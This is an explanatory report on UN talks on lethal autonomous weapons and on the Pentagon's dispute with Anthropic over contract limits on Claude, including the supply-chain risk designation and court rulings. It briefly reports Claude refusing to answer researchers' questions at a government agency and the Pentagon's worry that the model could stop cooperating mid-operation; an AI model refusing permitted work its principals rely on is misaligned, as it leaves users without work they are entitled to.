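Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that the rest support.

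An expert group finished its work in early September. According to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*, 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, which had been one of the main points of dispute. The ICRC had already welcomed the draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), saying it captured much of what the group had discussed. The group also discussed human review, and Kahn and colleagues quote a provisional text from May 2025 under which states were to take measures against automation bias.

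Campaigners wanted the treaty's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to turn the experts' text into law. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

They got less than that. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement"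 and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

Governments have moved from discussing these weapons to drafting a text, but no state has accepted a new legal limit. If the drafting group keeps to its schedule, the text will be ready in 2028. States would still have to adopt it and, if it is a treaty, ratify it. A binding text would not apply to countries that stayed out, and those most likely to stay out include some of the countries furthest ahead with these weapons.

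### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Even without a treaty, a supplier can restrict the use of its product by contract. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes a court opinion saying that Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to accept the term, but it refused on the 26th.

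The two positions conflict only over uses that are legal but that Anthropic's contract prohibited. Autonomous weapons are one such use, because no treaty bans them and the Pentagon's directive permits them after review. Under the terms as the court describes them, Claude could still help rank targets for an officer to approve, which it reportedly did in Maven.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes the restrictions as much broader than the two prohibitions in the quoted opinion. In a television interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Battlefield management could cover much of what Maven does.

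On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in its systems. He relied on two laws, so the company had to fight two cases.

Anthropic won the first case. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that one designation was invalid and that the government had made it to punish the company for speaking publicly. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in the California case requires a bad motive. The appeals court did not dispute that Anthropic had none, but it read the law in its own case as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk. The dissenting judge thought both laws required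 hostile intent.

The Pentagon argued that soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Its evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a potential operation would break its terms. The general worry is serious, because a commander can't plan around a tool that might stop working halfway through, but the evidence for it in this case is weaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

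On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. They argued that the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterwards, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before he made the formal finding (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

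The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The rehearing request was still pending at that point.

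Neither case will decide whether a language model is reliable enough to select targets without a person. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved to other companies' models. A contract limit can keep one supplier's model out of autonomous weapons, but it can't stop the Pentagon from building them with a model from a company that accepts "any lawful use".
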